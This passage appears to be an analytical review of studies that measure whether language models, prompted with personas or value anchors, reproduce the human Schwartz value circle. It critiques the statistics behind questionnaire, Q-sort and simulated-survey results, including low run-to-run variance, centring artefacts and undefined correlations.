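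At temperature 0, a deterministic model would therefore fill the plain prompt's table with only two kinds of row, one for "he" and one for "she". Any two values whose scores differed between those rows would correlate at exactly 1 or −1, and a value whose score stayed the same would have no defined correlation. In practice, a few nearly tied answers may also flip between runs, but that is still very little variation from which to infer the structure of nineteen values.

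### From a table of answers to a map

To map the value structure, researchers start from a table with 300 rows and nineteen columns, one column for each value's scores. They correlate every pair of columns, 171 pairs in all. Multidimensional scaling then turns each correlation into a distance and places nineteen points on a plane so that the gaps between them match those distances as closely as possible.

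One way to convert a correlation *r* into a distance is √(2(1 − *r*)), which gives 0 for a correlation of 1, about 1.41 for a correlation of 0, and 2 for a correlation of −1. Suppose there are four values, each uncorrelated with its two neighbours and correlated at −1 with the value across from it. The distances are then about 1.41 between neighbours and 2 between opposites. These are the sides and diagonals of a square, so the map reproduces the distances exactly.

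Real correlations seldom fit a plane exactly. In the human sample of *The psychology of romantic relationships*, which used a 57-item version of the questionnaire, openness to change correlated at −0.67 with conservation, and concern for others at −0.61 with self-enhancement. These correlations would make the diagonals 1.83 and 1.79. If the sides stayed at 1.41, no flat square would have those diagonals, so the program would have to find the arrangement with the smallest overall error.

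A map made this way has no natural orientation, because turning or reflecting it leaves all the distances unchanged. Rozen and colleagues therefore aligned each model's map with the map from Schwartz and Cieciuch's 53,472 people using Procrustes analysis, which shifts, turns and reflects one map until it lies as close as possible to the other. They then added up the squared distances between the two positions of each value. The total is the misfit, and a lower misfit means a closer match.

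The usual version of this calculation also scales both maps to the same size, which keeps the misfit between 0 and 1. The published figures fall within that range. On this scale, nineteen randomly scattered points have an average misfit of about 0.92 to an evenly spaced circle, and only about one random scatter in twenty has a misfit below 0.80.

### The results

Each cell gives the misfit at temperature 0, then at temperature 0.7.

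| | Plain | Value anchor | Demographic | Written character | Name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.92 / 0.88 | 0.23 / 0.22 | 0.53 / 0.74 | 0.25 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.28 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 0.87 / 0.69 | 0.11 / 0.11 | 0.42 / 0.75 | 0.39 / 0.28 | 0.71 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.18 / 0.16 | 0.47 / 0.47 | 0.58 / 0.58 | 0.60 / 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.61 / 0.44 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 0.29 / 0.22 | 0.37 / 0.40 | 0.45 / 0.44 |
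| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

With the plain prompt at temperature 0, the misfit ranges from 0.42 to 0.92, and three of the five available figures are about what random points would give. Gemma 2 27B has no figure for this prompt because some of its values had zero variance. Its figure for the demographic prompt is also missing, because the model's output was unusable. With value anchoring at temperature 0, the misfit is between 0.10 and 0.23 for every model.

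The other personas mostly fall in between, and some do as well as the anchors. At temperature 0.7, Gemma 2 27B came slightly closer to the human map with demographic sketches than with anchors, and GPT-4 did equally well with written characters and anchors. Results for the other personas are also less stable. When Rozen and colleagues gave the Llama models the items one after another instead of all at once, the 70B model's misfit for names at temperature 0.7 rose from 0.44 to 0.69, while its misfit for written characters at temperature 0 fell from 0.37 to 0.20. The misfit for anchors changed by no more than 0.04. Small differences between the other persona prompts are therefore weak evidence that one works better than another.

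Rozen and colleagues reported two problems with the plain prompt: the answers hardly varied between runs, and models gave different answers to items about the same value. In the first version of their paper, they concluded that language models cannot be treated as individuals with a coherent set of value priorities. The lack of variation doesn't support this conclusion, since a coherent individual's answers would hardly vary either. Different answers to items about the same value are better evidence, since they are visible within a single run. But people also find some items easier to endorse than others, so answers of 5, 5 and 3 to three items about tradition don't by themselves show incoherence.

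### Average scores that look human when the correlations don't

The models did much better on the ranking of values. For many combinations of model and prompt, the rank correlation with the human order was above 0.8. Like people, most models put benevolence near the top and power at the bottom. GPT-4 with the plain prompt was the exception. It ranked obedience to rules first, where people rank it sixteenth, and caring for loved ones eighteenth, where people rank it first. Low variance can't explain this oddity in GPT-4's answers, because average scores can be ranked even when answers barely vary between runs.

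A model can rank values much as humans do without having human-like correlations between them. If a model added one point to all its answers about tradition, tradition would move up the ranking, but its correlations with other values would stay the same. For Gemini with the names prompt at temperature 0, the published ranks give a correlation of about 0.84 with the human order, yet the misfit of the map is 0.71. At temperature 0.7, the correlation with the human order fell to about 0.49, while the misfit improved to 0.57. Which temperature looks more human-like for this model therefore depends on whether a study compares average scores or maps.

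### What randomness adds

Raising the temperature makes the answers vary more but gives the model no new information about who is answering. If a lack of variation were the whole problem, this should have brought the plain prompt's maps closer to the human one. It did for four models, though GPT-4's misfit fell by only 0.04. Gemma 2 27B, which had no misfit figure before the change, came out at 0.64. Gemma 2 9B's misfit nearly doubled, from 0.42 to 0.82, which is close to what random points would give.

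Sampling noise lowers the correlation between items unless they share that noise, as the signal and noise formula implies. Gemma 2 9B had the best plain-prompt map at temperature 0, but that map depended on small differences between nearly identical rows. The model may have answered in a slightly but systematically different way for portraits of men and of women, or a few flipped answers may have happened to fall in a pattern that improved the map. In either case, moderate sampling noise was enough to obscure these differences.

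Independent noise doesn't explain the improvement in the Llama models, because it would have given a misfit of around 0.9, and Llama 3.1 70B reached 0.44. The improvement probably arose because all 57 answers shared one conversation. A high score given by chance on an early item about novelty could make later answers favour excitement over security, so that the model builds a persona from a random start. This is some evidence that the model has learned which values go together, but it depends on the model treating its own chance answers as information about the respondent.

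With anchors, temperature made almost no difference, and no model's misfit changed by more than 0.02. The anchors make the personas differ so much that sampling noise hardly matters.

### Does anchoring reveal a structure or create one?

Anchoring may have worked because it supplied the variation that the plain prompt lacked, making a structure already present in the model detectable. Or the models may simply have been playing their assigned roles, in which case the structure belongs to the role-play. Rozen and colleagues lean towards the first explanation. They write that the circle emerged without explicit prompting and suggest that the models implicitly understand how human values are organised.

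Their own analysis shows that the circle comes from the way scores fell with distance from the anchored value. They arranged the values in their theoretical order, aligned the scores from all the anchored runs at the anchored value, and averaged them. The anchored value scored highest, its neighbours scored nearly as high, and values farther around the circle scored lower. For every model except Gemma 2 9B, the averaged scores resembled a sine wave.

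A sine wave of this kind guarantees a circular map. Suppose that each value has a position on the circle, given by an angle, and that the score of a value at angle θ, when the anchor is at angle φ, is

score = the value's own average + *A* cos(θ − φ),

where *A* is the strength of the anchor's effect. With anchors spaced evenly around the circle, each value has a variance of *A*²/2, and two values at angles θ₁ and θ₂ have a covariance of (*A*²/2) cos(θ₁ − θ₂). Their correlation is therefore

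*r* = cos(θ₁ − θ₂).

For nineteen evenly spaced values, this gives correlations of 0.95 between neighbours, about 0 between values a quarter of the way round, and nearly −1 between opposites. Sampling noise pulls all of these correlations towards zero but doesn't change their order. Other curves also give a circle if the scores fall with distance from the anchor in much the same way for every anchor. This may be why Gemma 2 9B has one of the best anchored maps even though its scores don't follow the sine wave.

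The circle comes from how models respond to the anchors. Each anchor mentions only one value, and the model has to fill in the other eighteen. When the anchor described only a devotion to obeying all rules and laws, Gemini answered as a person who also cares about tradition and has little interest in novelty. The anchors created the differences between respondents, and the model supplied the pattern in those differences. That pattern could reflect what the model learned about how values go together in people, which it can learn without holding the values itself.

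Much of this knowledge is available from language alone. *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* describes an experiment with the same 57 items and no respondents. The researchers turned the text of each item into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and treated each number as one person's rating of the item. They subtracted the questionnaire's average embedding from each item, because the wording that all items share otherwise hides the negative correlations. Across the 171 pairs of values, the correlations agreed with the human ones at 0.74. Cronbach's alpha was 0.77 for the best embedding model, slightly above the human average, and about −0.05 for random numbers used in place of embeddings. So a respondent that understood the items but had no priorities of its own could still reproduce much of the circle when asked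 to play somebody who has priorities.

The names prompt uses a title and a surname, which do not state any value. With names at temperature 0.7, Gemma 2 9B reached a misfit of 0.12, almost as good as with anchors, so at least for this model, the circle doesn't depend on an instruction to hold a value. However, the surnames come from five ethnic groups, and the structure may reflect the model's stereotypes about people in those groups.

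Part of the success with names may also come from the way researchers process the scores. In GPT-4's answers at temperature 0, the two kinds of benevolence, the two kinds of self-direction, and concern for justice tie exactly for first place, each 0.66 above the average of all items. The simplest explanation is that GPT-4 gave the same answer to all fifteen items measuring these five values, for every name. The correlations between the raw scores would then be undefined. But if the researchers first centred the scores by subtracting each run's average, all five would rise whenever that average fell. They would correlate at exactly 1, even though the answers never changed.

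These five values also lie on the same side of the human circle. Centring would place them all on one point in roughly the right region of the map, which may partly explain GPT-4's misfit of 0.32 for names. This explanation is a conjecture, because Rozen and colleagues mention centring for their rankings but not for their correlations. But the same risk applies to any study that centres nearly constant answers.

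### Evidence from inside the models

Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared a model's internal activity when it expresses a value with and without being told to. They collected two sets of replies to 26,334 questions that real users had put to chatbots, one with no instruction about values and one with an instruction to prioritise a particular value. Another model labelled whether each reply expressed the value. For each set, the researchers took the average internal activity during replies that expressed the value and subtracted the average during replies that didn't. The difference is a direction in the model's internal activity that corresponds to the value.

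The instructed and uninstructed directions for the same value overlapped. Han and colleagues extracted what the two directions had in common for each of Schwartz's ten original values and plotted the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Similar values clustered together, roughly in the circle that Schwartz's theory predicts. The match was fairly good for the four broad groups of values and better than chance for the ten separate values. The differences between the two directions did not form a circle.

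The researchers also added these directions to the model's activity while it answered a Schwartz questionnaire. Averaged over five languages, the uninstructed directions raised the score on the target value by 1.74 points on the six-point scale, and the instructed ones raised it by 2.21. After the researchers removed the part of each direction that lay along the other, the increases fell to 0.47 and 1.62. The instructed directions contain something extra that strongly affects questionnaire answers. Much of it is the same for all ten values, and it also makes the model follow some instructions unrelated to values.

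These results support a mixture of the two explanations. An instruction to hold a value draws on concepts that the model also uses when nobody mentions values, so role-play doesn't create the structure from nothing. The instruction also adds a general push towards compliance, which can make a persona's answers more extreme than the model's ordinary behaviour would suggest. The common directions come partly from the instructed replies, so the circle isn't a finding about uninstructed replies alone. A direction that separates replies about security from other replies shows that the model represents security as a concept, but not that it cares about security.

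### The 2026 study of value prompting

Two years later, *Teaching Values to Machines* (Yehudai, Rozen and Gera, 2026) applied the same method in a larger study. It tested seven models, ranging from Flan-T5-XXL (2022) to GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B (both 2025), with an older 40-item version of the questionnaire that measures the ten original values. Each prompt gave a full description of the value instead of a short phrase. For example, a person who values power cares about social status, prestige, and control over people and resources. The researchers repeated each prompt 100 times at temperature 0.7.

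They scored each map as 1 minus the misfit, so higher is better. With equal numbers of runs for each value, the seven models scored between 0.74 and 0.84. Ten randomly scattered points would score about 0.17, so the value circle appeared in all seven. Larger or newer models didn't reliably score higher. Llama-3-70B scored highest and GPT-OSS-20B lowest, and GPT-OSS-120B scored only slightly above GPT-OSS-20B.

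Yehudai and colleagues also tried to make the mixture of personas resemble a human population. According to research they cite, about 53% of people have no single dominant value. They filled this share of the table with runs that had no value prompt and divided the rest among the ten values in human proportions. The average score rose to 0.83, compared with 0.81 for the same proportions of values without the unprompted runs. Mixtral, however, scored slightly higher without the unprompted runs.

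Adding so many unprompted answers didn't damage the correlations. If the unprompted runs all gave exactly the average answers of the prompted ones, adding them would shrink every variance and covariance by the same factor and leave the correlations unchanged. A table can therefore consist mostly of stock answers and still show a clear structure if the remaining rows differ systematically, but the plain prompt in the earlier study produced no such rows.

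Comparing full descriptions with bare value names gives more direct evidence on whether the prompt supplies the structure. Yehudai and colleagues made this comparison using yes/no statements about politics, ethics and personality, not the value questionnaire. They measured how often a model agreed with each set of statements under each value prompt, combined the ten values into four broad groups, and correlated the groups' patterns of agreement. Opposed groups correlated negatively, as the theory predicts, when the prompts included full descriptions. When the prompts gave only the value's name, the four models whose results they show produced this pattern only partly.

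The names should have been enough if the models had needed only a reason to vary. The full descriptions already contain some of the structure. The one for tradition mentions being humble and respectful, and the one for conformity mentions politeness and obedience, so the model gets overlapping instructions for two neighbouring values. But a single word such as "power" or "achievement" is vague, and a description may help because it tells the model which meaning to use. Rozen and colleagues had obtained good maps from anchors of only a few words, though on a different test. The comparison shows that the prompt's wording contributes to the result, but not how much of the circle comes from it.

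Yehudai and colleagues also tried a prompt that contains a completed value questionnaire instead of a description of the respondent's values. They then gave the models questionnaires about other topics, such as charitable giving and everyday behaviour, and compared the links between values and reported behaviour with those found in people. Agreement averaged 0.42 after a completed questionnaire and 0.59 after a value description. GPT-OSS-120B did about equally well with either (0.68 and 0.66), while Llama-3-8B fell from 0.51 to 0.18. At least some models can therefore infer a consistent character from a set of ratings. But reported behaviour is still a questionnaire answer, and a persona's effect on questionnaires need not carry over to everyday replies. Yehudai and colleagues make no claim about the models' internal psychological states.

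## Ranking 140 moral statements: runs so alike that no structure can be estimated

On a rating scale, a model can give every statement a 5. Ranking forces it to place some statements above others, but its answers can still vary too little from run to run to estimate a value structure. Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and twelve language models sort the same 140 moral statements by priority. Each model did this ten times at temperature 0 and ten times at 0.7. Every sort was as spread out as the rules required, but in five of the 24 combinations of model and temperature, the runs were so alike that the researchers could not estimate a value structure.

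### Sorting statements into columns of fixed size

The study uses Q methodology, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s to study people's viewpoints on a topic. Participants sort statements into a grid whose columns have fixed sizes. The method then correlates people over items, rather than items over people as most questionnaire research does, so two people correlate highly if they sort the statements alike. Factor analysis groups similar people and merges each group's sorts into one typical sort, called a factor array. *Consciring subjects* (Moseya, Mashegoane and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the method with 33 South Africans who sorted 36 statements about epilepsy. The analysis found three viewpoints, and nearly all the health professionals shared the one based on conventional medicine.

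According to *A “transmission gap” between research and practice?*, researchers typically fix the column sizes because this is the most practical way to help people rank many items. Zheng and colleagues used these sizes:

| Column | −4 | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 | +4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statements | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 | 28 | 20 | 16 | 12 | 8 |

Most people would agree with most of the statements, but 56 of them have to go into the negative columns, the lowest of which is labelled "Extremely unacceptable". In one of the human factor arrays, that column includes "Protecting civil liberties is a core moral task of any just society". A low position is therefore better read as a lower priority than as a rejection.

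Each statement is labelled with one of Schwartz's nineteen values. Of the 140 statements, 42 are labelled as concern for justice and everyone's welfare, and none as stimulation, humility or control over resources. So the study can't test, for example, whether stimulation and security are opposites in the rankings.

Each model listed the identifiers of all 140 statements from highest to lowest priority, and a program then filled in the grid by putting the first eight into column +4, the next twelve into +3, and so on.

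### Spread within a run but not between runs

With these column sizes, every sort has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4.57, whatever the respondent thinks. This makes the correlation between two sorts easy to calculate. As *Resource, Collaborator, or Individual Cow?*, a Q study of Austrian farmers' views on animal welfare, gives it, the formula is

*r* = 1 − Σ*d*² / (2*Ns*²),

where *d* is the number of columns by which a statement's position differs between the two sorts, *N* is the number of statements and *s*² is the variance that all sorts have. For 140 statements and a variance of 4.57, the denominator is 1,280.

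Zheng and colleagues define a model's stability as the average of this correlation over all pairs of its runs. Gemini-2.5-Pro had a stability of 0.997 at temperature 0, so the squared differences between two of its runs added up to about 4, the same as if four statements had each moved by one column. For GPT-5.1, which had a stability of 0.473, the sum was about 675. Its statements typically moved 2.2 columns between runs, compared with 3.0 between two unrelated sorts.

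The correlation between two sorts is always defined, because the quotas force the statements apart within each sort. The correlation between two statements over a model's runs is different. It requires both statements to change column from one run to another, and ten identical sorts meet the quotas just as well as ten different ones. The average variance of a statement over the runs is

4.57 × (1 − stability).

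This gives 2.41 for GPT-5.1 and 0.014 for Gemini-2.5-Pro. In this design, then, high stability and a restricted range between runs are the same thing. (The quotas also force some negative correlation, since a statement can move up only if another moves down.)

### From the sorts to a similarity score

The human value structure comes from three factor arrays, based on 22, 8 and 5 people. Each statement has three coordinates, given by its column in each array. Leaving out one participant usually changed the arrays very little, but in one case the array based on five people correlated at only 0.75 with its original version.

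For each model, Zheng and colleagues start from a table with ten rows, one for each run, and 140 columns, one for each statement. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the runs differ most. The top three directions give each statement three coordinates, and statements that rise and fall together across runs end up close together.

The main similarity score, φ, is the correlation between the human and model coordinates after rotating the human arrangement to fit the model's as closely as possible. A second score, ρ, measures whether statements that are far apart in the human structure are also far apart in the model's, using all 9,730 pairs of statements.

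Zheng and colleagues interpret a φ near zero as weak correspondence, but even unrelated arrangements score above zero because the rotation is chosen to give the best fit. With 140 statements in three dimensions, chance alone gives an average φ of roughly 0.08 to 0.12, depending on how evenly the model's variation is spread over the dimensions.

The two structures are also built from different data. The human coordinates record where groups of people placed each statement. Principal component analysis normally begins by subtracting each statement's average over the runs, so the model's coordinates record only how the statements moved around that average. If a model reproduced one of the human factor arrays exactly in all ten runs, its priorities would match the human ones, but its structure would be undefined because the placements would not vary. If it then swapped a few statements at random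 in each run, φ would be around 0.1.

Zheng and colleagues don't explicitly say that they subtract the average, but one of their checks implies it. They say that three runs are too few for a three-dimensional structure, which is necessarily true only if the average has been subtracted. However, in another check they report φ for subsets of three runs, so some doubt remains.

### Stability beside similarity

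The table is ordered by stability at temperature 0.

| Model | Stability at 0 | φ at 0 | Stability at 0.7 | φ at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.473 | 0.372 | 0.478 | 0.366 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.546 | 0.277 | 0.608 | 0.341 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.599 | 0.371 | 0.773 | 0.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.728 | 0.186 | 0.751 | 0.156 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.759 | 0.047 | 0.759 | 0.048 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.794 | 0.174 | 0.820 | 0.123 |
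| Qwen3-Max | 0.803 | 0.237 | 0.865 | 0.144 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.863 | 0.139 | 0.863 | 0.198 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.997 | 0.065 | 0.982 | 0.042 |
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | 1.000 | undefined | 0.934 | 0.124 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | undefined | 1.000 | undefined |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.000 | undefined | 1.000 | undefined |

GPT-5.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 score clearly above chance at both temperatures, as does Qwen3-Max at temperature 0. Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro score at or below chance, and the other scores are not far above it. The distance score ρ is low throughout and is highest for DeepSeek-V3 at temperature 0, at 0.176.

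Unexpectedly, raising the temperature made the runs of six models more alike and those of only two less alike, so temperature was evidently not the main source of variation. Some of the variation may have come from server batching, which can change which of several nearly tied options a model picks even at temperature 0, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), gpt-4o-mini gave a different output about a quarter of the time when the same prompt was repeated at temperature 0. A ranking of 140 statements contains many near-ties, and a change near the top can affect everything the model writes after it.

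### Undefined, and nearly undefined

Zheng and colleagues call a condition degenerate if the runs differ in fewer than three independent directions, and they report its φ and ρ as undefined. They stress that this indicates neither high nor low alignment, because the data vary too little to estimate the structure. They are right to report it this way, since a zero would have made the two smaller Qwen models appear to have an inhuman value structure. The 300-run study of the Portrait Values Questionnaire likewise left a cell empty when some of a model's values had zero variance.

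However, the rule only detects complete collapse. Suppose seven of ten runs are identical, and each of the other three swaps a different pair of statements between neighbouring columns. Stability is 0.999, but the runs now differ in three independent directions, so the model still gets a φ. Only six statements determine the structure, and the other 134 are all at the same point.

Gemini-2.5-Pro at temperature 0 comes close to this. With a stability of 0.997, at most 22 statements can have changed column in any of the ten runs, so at least 118 never moved. If the averages were subtracted, those 118 all have the same coordinates, and at least 71% of the distances that go into ρ are exactly zero. Even if the other 22 statements are typical of the 140 and matched the human structure perfectly, φ could reach only about 0.40. The model would have needed an almost perfect match to equal GPT-5.1's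 0.372.

Zheng and colleagues describe Gemini-2.5-Pro as extremely stable yet weakly aligned. The stability is well supported, but the model's φ of 0.065 should be read in nearly the same way as the undefined result for Gemini-3-Flash-Preview, whose runs were only slightly more alike. At temperature 0.7, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview's runs varied enough to give a score of 0.124, about what chance would give. The extra randomness produced a low score where there had been none, but it didn't necessarily add any information about values.

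For degenerate conditions, Zheng and colleagues use the model's average sort instead. They correlate it with each of the three human factor arrays and keep the highest correlation. This works even for a model that never changes its answer, because it needs variation only between statements, which the quotas guarantee. Across all 24 conditions, the median of these highest correlations was 0.143 and the maximum was 0.332. The highest of three unrelated correlations would average about 0.07, so the typical model's priorities resembled a human viewpoint only slightly.

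These figures measure something different from φ. The two scores had a rank correlation of −0.41, so models whose average priorities looked more human tended to have less human-like structures. Zheng and colleagues take this as evidence that the structure contains information that average priorities don't. The same correlation might also appear if the structure mostly reflected chance differences between a model's runs.

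### Why two models gave the same ranking every time

Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B had a stability of 1.000 even at temperature 0.7, which is hard to explain by strong moral convictions. A model would need to give its preferred next statement a probability of about 99.95% at each step, on average, for ten independent runs to have an even chance of being identical. Yet many of the statements are close competitors, such as two about protecting children from degrading material.

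One possible explanation is a fixed random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. According to sample code in an October 2024 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Qwen API reference*, the seed defaults to 1234. Ten requests with the same seed could repeat a single draw ten times. But Google Cloud uses a random seed by default, and OpenAI says that its outputs may differ from request to request. Zheng and colleagues don't report the seed or the provider they used for the Qwen models.

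If the study accessed all three Qwen models the same way, the seed can't fully explain the identical sorts, because Qwen3-Max varied. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also notes that a seed controls only the randomness of sampling, and that differences due to batching need a separate remedy. Another possibility is that the two smaller models copied the identifiers in the order of the prompt. Copying a list requires no close decisions, so it would give the same ranking at either temperature. The study's saved outputs could settle this, since a copied list would be easy to spot. If either explanation is right, the identical sorts are very weak evidence of how firmly these models hold their priorities.

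### Do stable models score low because only noise is left?

In the table, φ tends to fall as stability rises. Zheng and colleagues did not report a correlation between the two, but it can be calculated from their published figures. The rank correlation is −0.75 over the nine models with a score at temperature 0, and −0.67 over the ten at temperature 0.7. When stability is measured on the full rankings instead of the columns, the correlations are −0.90 and −0.73. The correlations between ρ and stability measured on the columns are weaker, at −0.53 and −0.36.

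Leftover noise would produce this pattern. When a model's runs are nearly identical, the few statements that change rank may do so only because they were almost tied, and there is no reason to expect such ties to follow the human structure. Because φ is a correlation, it ignores the size of the differences between runs, so a few accidental swaps count as much as a wholesale reordering. The score would then move towards chance level as stability approached 1.

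Comparing temperatures gives this explanation a little more support, because it holds the model constant. Of the nine models with two scores, seven changed in stability, and in five of those φ moved in the opposite direction. The exceptions were GPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini-2.5-Pro. DeepSeek-V3 had the largest rise in stability, from 0.599 to 0.773, and the largest fall in φ.

But leftover noise can't explain all the low scores. Gemini-2.5-Flash had a stability of 0.759, so its statements moved by a typical standard deviation of about one column between runs. That should be enough variation to estimate structure, yet its φ was among the lowest. Removing Gemini-2.5-Pro, the only scored model that was almost constant at temperature 0, still leaves correlations of −0.74 and −0.55. The pattern depends more on the unstable models, since removing GPT-5.1, GPT-3.5-Turbo and DeepSeek-V3 at temperature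 0 weakens the correlation to −0.20. The main question may therefore be why these three unstable models score high.

One explanation is that their instability follows the meaning of the statements, as it may have for the Llama models that answered all 57 portraits in one conversation. A run that happens to begin with statements about personal freedom may continue with more of them, so statements on the same theme move up or down the ranking together.

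The order of the statements could produce a similar result. They are grouped by theme, and the first twenty are mostly about care and preventing harm. In the human array based on five people, these twenty have an average position of +1.4, against 0 for all statements. (Zheng and colleagues call this viewpoint "Liberty & Accountability", but most of the statements in its top column are about caring for others, so the names of the arrays may have been mixed up. The names don't affect the scores.) If a model favours statements near the start of the list more in some runs than in others, the first twenty would rise and fall together across runs. The model's structure would then partly match this array even if the meaning of the statements had no effect on its rankings. Shuffling the list would be an easy way to test this explanation, but Zheng and colleagues don't report doing so for the models.

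GPT-5.1, which had the highest φ, was also very sensitive to wording. When the researchers paraphrased the prompt and ran each version three times, the average rankings correlated at only 0.10 at temperature 0 and 0.30 at 0.7. Differences between runs can't explain this, because given GPT-5.1's stability, two averages of three runs each should correlate at about 0.73 if the wording made no difference. This sensitivity makes it hard to treat the model's φ as a property of the model alone.

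The models' training could also explain part of the pattern. The Gemini models score low whether they are stable or not, perhaps because of how Google trains them. But differences between companies don't explain all of it, because the correlations are still −0.86 and −0.75 without the Gemini models, and at temperature 0 φ falls steadily as stability rises within both the GPT and the DeepSeek models. Zheng and colleagues suggest that training and decoding affect how sharply a model commits to particular trade-offs, and that this changes its structure. Some stable models may really organise their moral priorities differently from these 35 people.

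Nine or ten models are too few to separate these explanations. Both of the main correlations are significant at the 5% level in a conventional test, but that test assumes independent observations, and several of these models come from the same developer. The results at the two temperatures also don't independently confirm each other, since they mostly involve the same models.

It is also unclear which conditions the analysis should include. In their check of full rankings against columns, Zheng and colleagues refer to 17 non-degenerate conditions, but their results table has scores for 19 (24 minus the five undefined ones). They don't explain the difference. Full rankings contain finer distinctions than columns, so they are unlikely to collapse where the columns still vary. The 17 may come from an earlier version of the data, or the check may have excluded two conditions for another reason.

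A better test would take one model with a known structure and change only how much its runs differ. One could start with GPT-5.1's sorts and shrink the differences between runs, adding the same small amount of random swapping each time. If φ fell towards chance as the differences shrank, that would show how much variation this method needs before a low score is evidence about values.

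## Simulated employees whose answers are narrow but too consistent

In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) had 37 models answer a workplace survey in the role of real employees. The simulated answers varied only about half as much as the employees' own, yet they were more consistent with one another. When models answered value questionnaires or ranked moral statements, by contrast, answers that barely varied had weak or undefined correlations.

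The survey measures attitudes to work rather than values, and a typical item is "I don't like changes". The result is still relevant to value items, because people rate both kinds of statement on the same sort of scale and researchers apply the same formulas to the ratings. Each persona in the workplace study describes a real person who filled in the same survey, so researchers can compare the simulated answers with that person's own. This comparison is usually not possible in studies of values.

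### The survey and its simulated respondents

In the spring of 2020, 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 items: 18 on their work performance, 18 on their attitudes towards change, 17 on their engagement with work and 15 on their engagement with change. Each of these four scales has three subscales. The items on work engagement have seven possible answers and the rest have five.

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė chose 100 of these employees and wrote a profile of each. The profile gave the employee's age, gender, education, length of service and sector, whether they were a manager, and a few other facts. It also included two ratings out of ten, for how intense the recent changes at work had been and how relevant they were to the employee. The models never saw the employees' answers to the 68 items. Each model answered all 68 in one conversation per profile, at temperature 0.7 where the provider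 allowed it, so its data table has about 100 rows, one per profile.

For the median model, an item's standard deviation was 0.55 times the human value on work performance and 0.47 times on work engagement. Cronbach's alpha was still higher than the human value in 79% of model-subscale combinations, with a median difference of 0.05.

Subscales that were distinct in the human data also merged. The researchers divided the average correlation between items from two different subscales by the average correlation between items from the same subscale. By convention, two subscales are too similar to count as separate if this ratio exceeds 0.85. It did for 4 of the 12 pairs among the simulated employees, and for 67% of the pairs in the average model. Personality traits also merged in a comparison of 244 models. In a study of Schwartz values, merging would make it harder to distinguish neighbouring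 values such as independence of thought and independence of action. It could also make the correlations between opposed values more positive, although centring the data would remove some of this effect.

The 67% covers only the pairs for which the ratio exists. Eight models had at least one pair with undefined correlations, and gpt-5.4-mini had a ratio for only five of the twelve pairs. It answered "I don't like changes" 560 times, across 28 personas, and chose 2 in 552 of those answers. Models with narrow answers therefore produced both undefined correlations and correlations that were too high in the same study.

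### Does less variance leave less to disagree about?

Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė think the models' answers are more consistent simply because they vary less, which leaves "less variance to disagree on". But by the signal and noise formula, lower variance raises a correlation only if the noise shrinks more than the signal.

The same researchers' follow-up, *Probable but Not Valid*, contains the figures needed to check this. It covers 47 models that write their answers as text, most of them from the first study, and fourteen "decision models", which return a probability for each point on the scale. For the decision models, the researchers weighted each point by its probability, averaged them and rounded the result to a whole number. The table shows the employees, the median text-writing model and some individual models, the last four of which are decision models.

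| | Standard deviation relative to people | Average correlation between items | Median alpha of the subscales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 263 employees | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| Median of 47 text-writing models | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.88 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| gpt-5.4-mini | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Mercury Decide | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.88 |
| Jev 1.13 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Clef | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.79 |
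| Kev 4B | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

Suppose a human item has a variance of 1. With an average correlation of 0.22, the items share 0.22 of that variance, and the other 0.78 is noise (which here includes whatever distinguishes one subscale from another). The median text-writing model has 0.54 of the human standard deviation, so its items have a variance of 0.29. With a correlation of 0.36, the shared variance is 0.10 and the noise is 0.19. The shared variance is therefore just under half its human size, while the noise is about a quarter. This is a rough estimate, because the two medians may come from different models, but the difference between the two reductions is large.

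If both parts had shrunk equally, the correlation would have stayed at 0.22. That is close to what happened with gpt-5.4-mini, whose answers have barely a quarter of the human standard deviation and an average correlation of 0.23.

Among the decision models, those with more varied answers tend to be more consistent. The rank correlation between their standard deviations and their alphas, calculated from the published figures, is 0.76. There are only fourteen models, and some are closely related, but this result is hard to reconcile with the researchers' explanation. If narrowness alone made answers consistent, the models with the narrowest answers should have the highest alphas. Rounding probably contributes to the pattern. When two personas differ by less than a point, rounding either removes the difference or turns it into a full point, and which happens can change from item to item. This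 adds noise, which matters most when the personas are nearly alike.

Newer models also give narrow answers. In *Probable but Not Valid*, the eleven newest text-writing models, which include Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, had a median standard deviation 0.46 times the human one, compared with 0.56 for the older models. The difference isn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, but there is no sign that the range is widening.

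### One profile behind every answer

A person's answer to an item depends on many things that no profile records, such as a bad week or a particular reading of the question. The noise probably shrinks so much because the model bases all 68 answers on the same profile alone.

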